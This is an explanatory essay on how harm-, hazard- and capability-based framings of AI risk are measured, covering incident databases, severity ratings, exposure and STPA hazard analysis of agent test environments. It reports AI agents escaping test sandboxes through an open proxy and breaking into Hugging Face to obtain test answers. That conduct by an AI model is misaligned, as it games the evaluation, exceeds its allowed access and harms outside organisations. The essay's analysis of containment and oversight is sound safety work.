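# What harm-based, hazard-based and capability-based framings of AI risk make measurable

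## Three ways to describe the same AI risk

AI risk assessment means judging how likely an AI system is to cause damage and how bad that damage would be. The companies that build the most capable systems do it, as do regulators, independent testers and academics, and governments increasingly ask for it. The European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and the safety commitments that 16 AI developers signed at a summit in Seoul all recommend assessing large-scale risks. They mostly leave the method open, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, so assessors must first decide what to measure.

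People in the field describe an AI risk in one of three ways. A harm-based description starts from the injuries and losses that AI systems cause. A hazard-based description starts from the conditions that could cause them, such as a missing safeguard, and a capability-based description starts from what a system is able to do. All three can refer to the same risk, but each requires different evidence. To measure harms, people look at news reports and victims. To measure hazards, they examine the design of the system and its surroundings, and to measure capabilities, they test the system.

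### From an ability to a harm

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that carries out long tasks by itself, running commands, reading the results and picking the next step. An agent's ability to break into computer systems does no damage on its own. Somebody has to run the agent, and it needs a network path to a machine that is worth attacking and has a flaw. If those conditions hold and the agent makes the attempt, it breaks in. The break-in may then lead to a harm, such as a hospital losing its records, or do little damage if the defenders notice in time. The causal chain therefore runs from an ability, through a condition in which that ability could do damage, to an event (the break-in) and finally a harm.

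A case from July 2026 had all of these links. OpenAI (2026) reported that during an internal test of hacking skill, its models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get the answers to the test. The ability was finding and combining previously unknown software flaws. The conditions included a proxy server that connected the otherwise isolated environment to the outside, and OpenAI's decision to leave off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the outcome as unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with the models that the public downloads.

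Researchers who use the harm framing measure the end of this chain, which is how many break-ins did damage, to whom, and at what cost. Under the hazard framing, they measure the middle, which includes the open proxy and the *controls*, the technical or organisational safeguards that prevent a hazard from becoming harm or limit the damage. Under the capability framing, they measure the beginning, which is the agent's skill.

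A result at one link does not necessarily carry over to the next. Jackson and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves, because a higher test score affects society only through attackers, targets and defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, likewise locates risk partly in a model's interactions with people, institutions and other technology. If an agent becomes twice as good at breaking in, damaging break-ins might double or hardly change, depending on whether attackers had lacked skill or something else.

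### What engineers mean by hazard and risk

Safety engineers had defined harm, hazard and risk well before language models existed. A standard source for these definitions is *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards for any kind of product. They reviewed and confirmed it in July 2025. The guide defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a *hazard* as a "potential source of harm". *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity.

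A hazard in this sense can exist without any event occurring. The entry *hazard* (2013) in Electropedia, an online technical vocabulary, gives electric shock, crushing and drowning hazards as examples. A swimming pool is a drowning hazard even when nobody is swimming, and the open proxy in the July case was a hazard before any model found it.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 also breaks the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a "hazardous event" (an event that can cause harm), and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The guide gives no formula, but the simplest approach is to multiply probabilities for these parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs its agent 1,000 times a year on a network with a way out to the internet, that one run in 200 ends in a break-in, and that defenders stop four break-ins in five before they do any damage. The company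 should then expect 1,000 × 1/200 × 1/5 = 1 damaging break-in a year. Closing the way out for half of the runs, or stopping nine break-ins in ten, would halve that figure without changing what the agent can do. The figure leaves out severity, which could range from an afternoon's lost work to the shutdown of a power grid.

ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer Guide 51 for advanced AI because its subject is the protection of people. A more basic problem is that many AI writers use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, as Khlaaf (2023) found in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Khlaaf illustrates the difference between hazard and risk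 with a language model whose biased output favours some groups over others. The biased output is the hazard, and the risk is a pair of judgements about it, in this example "critical" severity and a likelihood between one in 1,000 and one in ten.

### When a hazard is an event

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses "hazard" in a different sense. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an "AI incident" as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. An "AI hazard" has almost the same definition, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats both definitions. It is a template meant for governments to share, so national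 reporting schemes may well adopt the wording.

The two vocabularies produce different counts. Suppose an open proxy lets an agent out a hundred times in a year, and defenders stop it each time before it does damage. An engineer records one hazard, the proxy, while under the OECD's definition there may be a hundred. If no agent ever finds the proxy, the engineer still records one hazard, but a count of events is zero. The closest term in Guide 51 to the OECD's "AI hazard" is "hazardous event".

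The wording of the OECD definition reduces the conflict. It includes the word "circumstance", and Perset and Aranda clarify that hazards can be elements of a system's design, training and operating context, so a badly isolated test environment might qualify. But the monitor described in OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* identifies hazards from clusters of news articles about the same event, and news articles rarely cover a proxy that nobody has exploited.

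The two bodies also define harm differently. The OECD's list includes violations of rights and disruption of critical infrastructure, and it counts financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. By that list the July break-in was an incident, since Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. A strict reader of Guide 51 could argue that it caused no harm, because no one was hurt and copying a dataset does not obviously damage it. Whether the break-in adds to a count of harms therefore depends on the definition used.

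From here on, *harm* means actual damage to people, groups, property, rights or the environment, which is closer to the OECD's scope. A *hazard*, as engineers use the word, is a source or condition that could lead to harm, whether or not it has. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. A *near miss* is an event that could plausibly have led to serious harm but did not. The OECD counts such events among its "AI hazards". An event that does minor harm but could easily have done serious harm is both an incident and a near miss.

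### Ability, inclination and thresholds

*Capability* means what an AI system can do when someone tries competently to get it to do it. The definition specifies competence because an agent with poor tools or clumsy instructions will look weaker than it is. Testers call the work of bringing out a model's full ability *elicitation*. OpenAI left its filters off in July because it wanted to estimate the models' maximum hacking ability, and a model that declines to attack shows little of that ability.

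*Propensity* is how often a system does something it is able to do, under stated conditions. An agent might break into nine out of ten test machines when told to, but break into one unasked in only one of 10,000 ordinary tasks. A company worried about criminals getting hold of the agent needs the first rate. The second is more useful to a company worried about everyday use by its own staff, provided the test tasks resemble their work.

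Thresholds also come in two kinds. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which stated safeguards become mandatory. For instance, a developer might have to lock down access once its agent can take over a well-defended company network without help. A *risk threshold* is the highest likelihood of a given severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 concerns risks that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This quantifies the severity, but a complete risk threshold would also need a figure for the likelihood, which "plausibly" doesn't provide.

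### What makes something measurable

A measurement needs a unit, a counting rule, a denominator and a known error. For the agent's hacking skill, the unit could be a machine that the agent fully controls. The counting rule settles doubtful cases, such as whether a break-in counts if the tester gave a hint. The denominator is the number of attempts. If the agent takes over 12 machines in 40 attempts, its success rate is 30%, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval is about 16% to 44%. A second agent that scored 40% on the same test would not be clearly better.

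Measures of harm need the same four things, and the denominator is usually the hardest to get. It should be *exposure*, meaning the amount of use or the number of people over which harm could occur. Few outsiders know how many hours the world's AI agents run. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation of the OECD's monitoring data, reports a growing number of incidents but a stable rate once the count is divided by all the AI-related events that the system detects. The growth is therefore little evidence that AI has become more dangerous, but the stable rate doesn't settle the question either, because the number of news events depends on press attention and only loosely on use. Counting rules can also change the figures. When articles about one event disagree, the OECD's monitor uses the majority label, so two articles out of three can change an "incident" to a "hazard".

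In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) make hazards measurable by linking a component of a system to one of its attributes, the attribute to a measure, and the measure to a hazard and a harm. They define a hazard as a condition in which an attribute leaves its expected range, and a criterion sets the limit of that range. For the test environment, the attribute could be the number of network routes to the internet, with a criterion of zero. Even one route would then be a hazard, and an inspector can find it before any agent does.

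Measuring the wrong thing precisely is also an error. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 academic papers. About 57% of the measures assessed the model and 43% assessed its output, with some overlap, while only a quarter covered how users interact with that output. Many had no clear connection to where people experience harm, and many came without guidance on what score should prompt a change.

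For anyone trying to prevent harm, a measure's timing matters as much as its accuracy. A *lagging indicator* changes only after the harm has occurred, while a *leading indicator* changes early enough before the harm for people to act.

Risk can't be measured directly, so assessors often use indicators. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable stand-in for the level of a risk, and a *key control indicator* is a measurable stand-in for the strength of the controls against it. Jackson and colleagues describe models of cyberattack risk that use scores on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, as key risk indicators. Experts estimate how much an AI system with a given score would raise an attacker's chances. A key control indicator for the same risk might be the share of staged break-ins that a company's monitoring catches.

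### Who works in each framing

Incident researchers, who collect reports of what has gone wrong, work with harm. So do sociotechnical scholars, who study a technology together with the people and institutions around it. Safety engineers, who come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, work with hazards. AI developers and the evaluators who test their models work mostly with capabilities.

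These groups sometimes criticize one another's methods. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that developers tend to call a model safe because tests at release found nothing bad. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, in which test flights are only one step. Developers can fairly answer, drawing partly on Jackson and colleagues, that classical engineering methods assume someone can list in advance the ways a system may fail, and that nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI model.

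Most frameworks mix the framings, often within a sentence. One developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets capability thresholds that describe what a system might do or help someone do, but tracks an ability only if a causal pathway leads from it to severe harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models each risk as a hazard, an event and a consequence, then classes the model's capabilities as hazards, though it describes this choice as partly subjective. Feakins and colleagues quote Guide 51's definitions but list weapons-related capabilities as a "hazardous event", although an ability is not an event. Guide 51's definition of a hazard, "potential source of harm", is broad enough to cover an ability. Distinguishing hazards from capabilities is still useful, because a company can quickly close a proxy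 without making the agent any less skilled.

Some of the mixing of these framings is deliberate. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the international report recommends using threat modelling, capability evaluations and incident reporting together. Each supplies evidence at a different time.

| Framing | Object measured | Typical evidence | When the evidence becomes available |
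|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Damage that has occurred | Incident counts, impact studies | After the damage, and after someone reports it |
| Hazard | Conditions that could lead to harm, and the controls against them | Hazard analyses, tests of controls, near-miss reports | From the design stage for analyses; once a control exists for tests; after an event for near misses |
| Capability | What a system can do under competent elicitation | Evaluation results compared with thresholds set in advance | Once there is a model to test, often before release |

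## Counting and assessing harms that have happened

A usable count of harms that have already happened takes six steps, each of which calls for judgement. Researchers have to find the events, decide whether an AI system contributed to them, merge reports of the same event, classify the harm, rate its severity and divide by exposure. Two widely used counts of AI incidents differ by a factor of about ten.

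Three public projects show different ways to find and assess harms. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, takes reports from the public and has human editors review them. The OECD's monitor uses language models to find incidents in the news. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the harm in each report in the AI Incident Database, and doesn't look for incidents itself.

### Finding the events

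The OECD's monitor starts with Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups each day relate to AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD says this process identifies about 30 incidents and hazards a day, which it expects are only a subset of those worldwide.

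The AI Incident Database finds fewer events, but people check them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of AI statistics, rates its records as higher in quality, but slower to appear and skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases. The editors try to correct the skew by searching elsewhere, and their choice of where to search affects what the database contains. One editor, Daniel Atherton, noticed reports of AI-manipulated media around an election in Kosovo and searched back through the local press. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur.

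Both projects depend on somebody noticing a harm and publishing something about it. People notice a deepfake of a politician because its makers want an audience. A job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring model may never learn that a model was involved. The AI Incident Database does have an entry on hiring tools that allegedly scored applicants in secret, but it is one entry regardless of how many applicants the tools scored.

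### Deciding whether AI contributed

An AI system contributed to a harm if the harm would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without the system. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it. One entry in the database concerns the allegation that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. Even with the full chat logs, an investigator could not be sure what the gunman would have done with only a search engine. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that some uncertainty of this kind would remain even if the law forced companies to report, because logs can be incomplete or lost.

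The editors deal with this by recording allegations. They define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, and most of their titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". The definition also includes near misses, such as self-driving cars that ran red lights. A count from this database is therefore a count of published allegations, some of which involve no actual harm. Readers who need firmer evidence of cause can use the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, a separate set of annotations that marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the taxonomy had been applied to 188 of more than 750 incidents.

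The OECD's language models make a different kind of error, which is to confuse incidents with hazards. Of 17 consecutive entries from 4 and 5 December 2026 on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, 6 were labelled "incident" and 11 "hazard". Three of the hazards were warnings about AI from public figures rather than events that nearly did harm. The warnings came from the head of the British intelligence service MI6, Bill Gates, and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Another hazard was Tesla's plan for worldwide autonomous driving by 2027. The monitor also labelled a romance scam in Taiwan an incident, although bank staff and police stepped in before the victim lost any money.

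A user of such data can estimate this error with little work by reading a random sample of the incidents. If the monitor lists 400 incidents and 80 of the 100 sampled involved actual harm, the corrected total is about 320, give or take 30. This correction doesn't account for events missing from the list.

### One event or thousands

Several newspapers may cover the same event, so the compilers have to merge their reports. The OECD's system compares each new summary with the ten most similar existing entries and uses a language model to check whether they match. It adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD says later articles are likely to become a separate event, so an event may be counted again if it returns to the news because of a lawsuit or trial. Duplicates can also appear on the same day. On 4 December the monitor had separate entries for a "Bitcoin Market Crash" and a "Bitcoin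 Sell-Off", both about a fall below $50,000 that the press linked to fears of AI breaking encryption.

Human editors have the opposite difficulty of deciding how far to split up an event. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for all of this. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that each family's experience could count as a separate incident, and that it is unclear when the harm began or ended. For systems that repeat a failure many times, the database's editors have proposed grouping the repeats as "variants" of one known incident.

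One entry can therefore represent almost any amount of harm. A recent entry in the AI Incident Database describes a man in Washington who lost $13,000 to extortionists using what was probably an AI copy of his daughter's voice. Another covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake. The OECD's monitor has one entry for AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year, and one for a student caught cheating in a South Korean exam. To know how many people AI has harmed, researchers need to record the number of victims separately.

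### Rating the severity

The MIT tracker adds some of the missing detail by using a language model to rate every incident on 13 types of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and violations of human rights. Each type is rated on five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten of the types come from an earlier taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation, as MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* explains. An incident can cause several types of harm, so adding up the incidents in each category would count some of them more than once.

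How reliable are the ratings? In a pilot, the tracker's team asked two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to rate ten incidents separately, using only the reports in the database. The team measured their agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Quadratic-weighted kappa squares each disagreement, so a gap of one level counts as 1 and a gap of three levels counts as 9. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.31 between the two reviewers on severity, which means their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would have produced. Kappa can be misleadingly low when most ratings fall on the same level, which is plausible here because few incidents cause ten kinds of harm at once. Even so,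 a claim that "severe" incidents rose by 10% would mean little if two experts often can't agree on which ones are severe.

The team also tested eight language models against the labels that the reviewers settled on after discussion. On severity, several models agreed with those labels at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in 94% of repeated runs, on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 69%. These results support using a model to rate thousands of reports, but the reviewers' agreement score was only 0.31, which is a low standard to match. A model can also be consistent by repeating the same mistake. The pilot covered only the ten original types of harm, and the team used the same ten incidents to improve its instructions to the models for a separate rating, the risk level under the EU's AI Act. MIT plans a larger study, with some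 incidents held back for checking.

### Why the totals differ

Stanford HAI counted 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, or about 30 a month, up 55% from 233 for 2024. It gives a six-month average of 326 incidents a month for the OECD's monitor, with a peak of 435 in January 2026. The all-time totals differ by a similar factor. Entry numbers on the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page had reached 1783, while the OECD's monitor held about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026.

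| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where events come from | Submissions and editors' searches | News articles in many languages | The AI Incident Database |
| Who classifies them | Human editors | Language models | A language model |
| What one entry is | An alleged harm or near harm | A group of articles labelled incident or hazard | A database entry with 13 severity ratings |
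| Main distortions | Editors' time and choice of subject; English-language news | Press attention; duplicates; warnings labelled as hazards | Those of the AI Incident Database, plus rating errors |

Much of the gap comes from the OECD's automated search, which covers more languages and needs no editor's time. The all-time figures also include hazards, which widens the gap further. The monitor held about 18,935 entries around 10 November, so it gained roughly 725 in under four weeks. That is a pace of about 850 a month, including the speeches and product plans.

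Trends within one source can mislead too. In November 2024 the OECD switched from older machine-learning methods to language models for classifying events, and it has been reclassifying the earlier events to match. Until it finishes, a trend from 2022 to 2025 may partly reflect the change of method. The AI Incident Database adds some incidents years after they were reported, so its totals for past years keep growing. In September 2026, for example, its editors added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who used a licence-plate camera system to follow his estranged wife, which had been in the news in 2022 (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*).

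For the same reason, the number of new entries in a quarter is not the number of new harms. By Atherton's count, the database added 108 entries from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July, a 36% increase over the previous quarter. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), the February–April batch came partly from searches for missed incidents in Balkan news. The May–July batch included the Kosovo project and a collection of older robotaxi cases.

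### Dividing by exposure

Suppose an AI assistant causes 100 incidents in one year, over 10 million hours of use, and 200 incidents the next year, over 30 million hours. Incidents have doubled while use has tripled, so the rate has fallen by a third, from 10 to about 6.7 per million hours. Someone deciding whether to use the assistant cares mostly about the rate. A regulator or an insurer also has to care about the total, because there are twice as many victims.

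That calculation assumes that researchers hear about the same share of incidents in both years. A reported count is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share reported

If reported incidents doubled from 100 to 200 from one year to the next while use tripled, the true incident rate could have fallen or risen, depending on the share of incidents that researchers heard about. If they heard about 10% in the first year, 1,000 incidents happened. If growing press interest raised the share to 20% in the second year, there were again 1,000 incidents, and the true rate fell by two thirds. If journalists lost interest and the share halved to 5%, there were 4,000 incidents, and the true rate rose by a third.

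The OECD uses the amount of AI news as a substitute for the amount of AI use, and notes on its incident monitor's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This doesn't show whether AI use has become safer, because a boom in articles about AI stock prices would also lower that share.

Some incident counts have better denominators. Robotaxi operators know how many miles their cars have driven, and in a survey of organisations the denominator is the number that answered. In a survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, which used the OECD's definition of an incident, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in 2024 and again in 2025. Among those that had any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Stanford HAI cautions that the survey had no respondents from China. The survey also counts organisations rather than how much they use AI, so a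 company that used AI ten times as much as the year before still counts once.

The survey suggests how many incidents the public lists miss. If its 8% rate holds for just 10,000 organisations, 800 of them had at least one incident in a year, more than twice the number of incidents the AI Incident Database lists worldwide for 2025.

### Estimating what nobody reported

Researchers can use the overlap between two lists of incidents to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose list A has 300 incidents, list B has 200, and 60 appear on both. List A then contains 60 of B's 200 incidents, or 30%. If A also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 300 ÷ 0.3 = 1,000. The two lists together have 440 different incidents, so 560 would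 be missing from both.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. That assumption fails when both lists draw on the same news. Suppose 1,000 incidents reach the press, 200 as big stories and 800 as small ones. List A includes 80% of the big stories and 17.5% of the small ones, which makes 160 + 140 = 300. List B includes 60% and 10%, which makes 120 + 80 = 200. The lists are as long as before, but they now share about 110 incidents, 96 big stories and 14 small ones. The estimate drops to 300 × 200 ÷ 110, or about 545, when the true figure is 1,000. The 1,000 also excludes incidents that never reached the press.

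In the extreme case, one list is a copy of the other, as with the MIT tracker, which takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. Comparing the two would give an estimated total equal to the number of incidents already listed, which would suggest that none were missing. A useful second list has to come from a different kind of source, such as hospital records, insurance claims or customer complaints. The OECD plans to add court rulings, decisions by supervisory authorities and direct submissions to its monitor, which would help.

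Company filings contain too few identifiable AI incidents to be useful as one of the lists in the two-list method. Researchers who checked a set of 307 incidents against company filings could identify only 4 of them there, or 1.3%, so a single extra match would cut the estimate by a fifth. The result also doesn't show that companies broke disclosure rules. Listed companies must tell investors about serious risks to their business, but an event that seriously harms one person may be too small to affect a large company's accounts. Some developers are private and file nothing, and a filing's description of an incident can be too vague to match.

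Companies' general statements that AI might cause harm are no substitute for records of harm that has happened. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed over 30,000 filings from more than 7,000 companies in the United States and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the passages were generic or gave little detail on what the company was doing about the risk.

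Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, attributes companies' silence largely to liability. A person who sues a company for damages has to establish a harm, and their lawyers could demand to see the company's internal record of AI harms. The companies that understand a failure best therefore have the most reason not to record it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) adds that many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". Governments could collect incidents themselves, but the data might increase the liabilities of powerful companies. McGregor suggests that governments begin with security incidents, for which they already have procedures and more political support. Reporting laws so far cover only the most serious cases.

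### Harms that no single event shows

Even a complete list of incidents would miss some harms. If companies hire fewer beginners because AI can do part of the work, no particular person can show that they were denied a job, because the job was never advertised. MIT accepts that its tracker misses diffuse harms such as labour displacement. Paeth and colleagues describe a similar problem with YouTube's recommendations, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any single viewer was harmed, though the effect on society could be serious.

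Measuring such a harm requires an impact study, which compares what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without AI. That estimate usually comes from a comparison group. In an invented example, employers used to hire 100 young people a year into jobs where AI can do many of the tasks, and now hire 70. In jobs where AI can do little, hiring fell from 100 to 80. AI could hardly have caused that 20% drop, so only about 10 percentage points of the 30% drop in the first group might be due to AI.

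The result depends on the assumption that hiring in both kinds of job would have changed equally without AI, which could be false. Software companies, for example, may have hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back for reasons unrelated to AI. AI could also affect the comparison group, if young people who can't find office work apply for other jobs instead. Labour economists call a job "exposed" when AI could do a large share of its tasks, even if nobody in that job uses AI yet, so the term differs from exposure as a count of actual use.

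Three studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about AI's effect on young workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report by the news site Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

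Some of this disagreement arises only because the studies measured different things. Hiring can fall a long way while headcount stays the same. A company with 100 employees might lose and replace 20 of them each year. If the job market worsens and only 12 leave, the company needs only 12 replacements, so its hiring falls by 40%. A study of total employment would miss this drop, which mostly hurts people looking for their first job.

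The Canadian result is harder to reconcile with the other two because it concerns the comparison group. If youth hiring fell about as much in jobs that AI barely touches, something other than AI probably explains most of the fall. The results could also differ because the three countries differ in how quickly companies adopted AI or how easily they can dismiss staff. To find out, researchers would have to use the same outcome, age group and measure of exposure in all three. For now, there is fairly good evidence that AI has hurt some young job seekers in exposed occupations in the United States and France, but evidence of large overall job losses is lacking in all three countries.

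Organisations also write impact assessments before they deploy a system. These are forecasts, but they are easily confused with impact studies. Suppose a city plans to use a model to detect benefit fraud, and predicts in its assessment that the model will wrongly flag 2% of honest claimants. A year later, auditors check 1,000 honest claimants and find that the model flagged 50 of them, or 5%. Only the audit is evidence of harm, and it shows that the forecast was too low. The assessment may still have been worth writing, since the auditors learned from it what to look for.

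An assessment is most useful when someone can later prove it wrong, so it should name the group at risk, the expected size of the effect and a date for checking. The organisation should also collect data on that group before launch. For example, once a system has taken over flagging suspicious claims from human staff, the organisation can't find out how many honest claimants the staff used to flag.

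### How the harm comes about

Incident reports can also show how AI causes harm. CSET analysed reports from the AI Incident Database and identified six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse of AI, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harms, which arise from how an organisation fits a system into its surroundings.

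Recent entries in the database illustrate most of them. Apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes do harm when they work as designed, while a criminal who clones a daughter's voice for a fake kidnapping call is misusing a general tool. An attacker reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. In an AI failure, a delivery robot in Chicago crashed into a bus shelter, reportedly because it did not detect the glass. When a law firm files a brief with citations that a model made up, both the model and the lawyer who should have checked them have failed. A better model would help with the robot and the brief, but not with the nude-image apps.

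CSET also concluded that, so far, the risk of harm has correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. It notes that many harms involve single-purpose systems, and criticises policies that use general capability, often approximated by computing power, to predict which systems will do harm. This criticism is fair for past harms. For example, police have reportedly arrested innocent people because of false matches from facial recognition systems, which are single-purpose.

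A collection of incidents is a poor basis for measuring the correlation between capability and harm, because it leaves out the systems that did no harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 simple systems cause 50 incidents and 10 highly capable ones cause 5. The capable systems cause ten times as many incidents per system, but someone who reads only the incident reports will see ten times as many incidents from simple systems and may conclude that capability hardly matters. A proper comparison would adjust for the number of systems, how much people use them, and how severe the incidents are.

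The events of 2026 make this gap more important, because much weaker models clearly could not have caused them. The break-in at Hugging Face in July required models that could find and combine unknown software flaws. By December, according to an entry on the OECD's monitor, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic after both companies reported that their agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside organisations.

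Most recorded harm still fits CSET's description. Of the 148 entries that Atherton grouped for May to July, 27 concerned scams and impersonation and 25 concerned political influence operations. Only 11 concerned AI agents and cybersecurity, and several agent cases from late July came too late for that batch. Editors' choices also affect these numbers. Cloned voices and fake videos don't require the most capable models, so strict controls on those models would probably have stopped few of the 27 scam and impersonation cases, though they might have prevented the July break-in.

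## Analysing hazards and measuring the controls against them

A company can't learn from incident records how to prevent a kind of harm that has never happened. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power handle this by analysing hazards before anything goes wrong. They begin with a loss they want to avoid, work out which conditions could lead to it, and write requirements that rule those conditions out. Inspectors can check whether the requirements are met and measure how well each safeguard works once it exists.

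### From a loss to a requirement

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to analyse hazards in systems that combine software, machinery and people. It is based on her observation that a system can cause an accident even when every part works as designed, because nobody has controlled how the parts interact. Suppose a company wants to measure an agent's hacking skill inside an isolated computing environment, and no such test has ever caused harm.

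The analysts first name the losses that the company refuses to accept, such as damage to another organisation's systems or data and theft of the company's own confidential data. People can usually agree on a short list of losses, but nobody could list everything an agent might do.

They then list the hazardous states, meaning states of the system that would lead to a loss if other conditions were bad enough. One is that the agent can exchange data with machines outside the environment. Another is that the agent is running and nobody can stop it. Poor security at an outside organisation would make a loss more likely, but it doesn't belong on the list because the company doesn't control it.

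The third step is to draw the control loop. The staff who run the test are the controllers, and they act on the agent by granting it access, starting a run, or stopping one. They use feedback from logs and alerts to infer what the agent is doing, and they can be wrong. For example, if the logs omit one kind of network traffic, the staff may believe that the environment is closed when it is open.

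Next, the analysts ask how each control action could be unsafe. The columns below show STPA's four standard versions of this question.

| Control action | Not taken when needed | Taken when unsafe | Too early, too late or out of order | Ended too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent network access | No hazard; the test simply fails | Staff open a route that leads outside the environment | Staff open a route before the monitoring is running | Staff leave a temporary route open after the test |
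| Stop the run | Staff let the run continue after a serious alert | Staff shut down the monitoring too, while other agents are still running | Staff stop the run after the agent has reached an outside machine | Staff let the run resume before they understand the alert |

Finally, the analysts turn each unsafe action into a constraint. If the unsafe action is that staff open a route before the monitoring is running, the constraint is that the system must not let any route open until it receives a signal that the monitor is working. The analysts also ask why staff might break a constraint. An alert about a run at 3 a.m. could go to someone who is asleep, so the company needs a second person on call, or an automatic pause if nobody answers.

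A rule against stopping a run "too late" needs a number before anyone can test it. If earlier tests suggest the agent would need at least 40 minutes to get from an open route to a valuable machine outside, then detecting the problem, deciding what to do and stopping the run must together take less than 40 minutes. The company might allow 15 minutes to detect, 20 to decide and 1 to stop. A more skilful agent would need less time, so the company must recalculate the limit for each new model.

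### Failures, fault trees and probabilities

Two older methods for finding hazards work differently. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers go through the components one by one, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects upwards. They build a *fault tree* by starting from an unwanted event and working down through the combinations of causes that could produce it. For the test environment, an FMEA would cover what happens if the firewall crashes. It might well miss a service that forwards requests to the internet as designed, since that service hasn't failed. A fault tree could include the service, but only if somebody thought of it as a possible cause.

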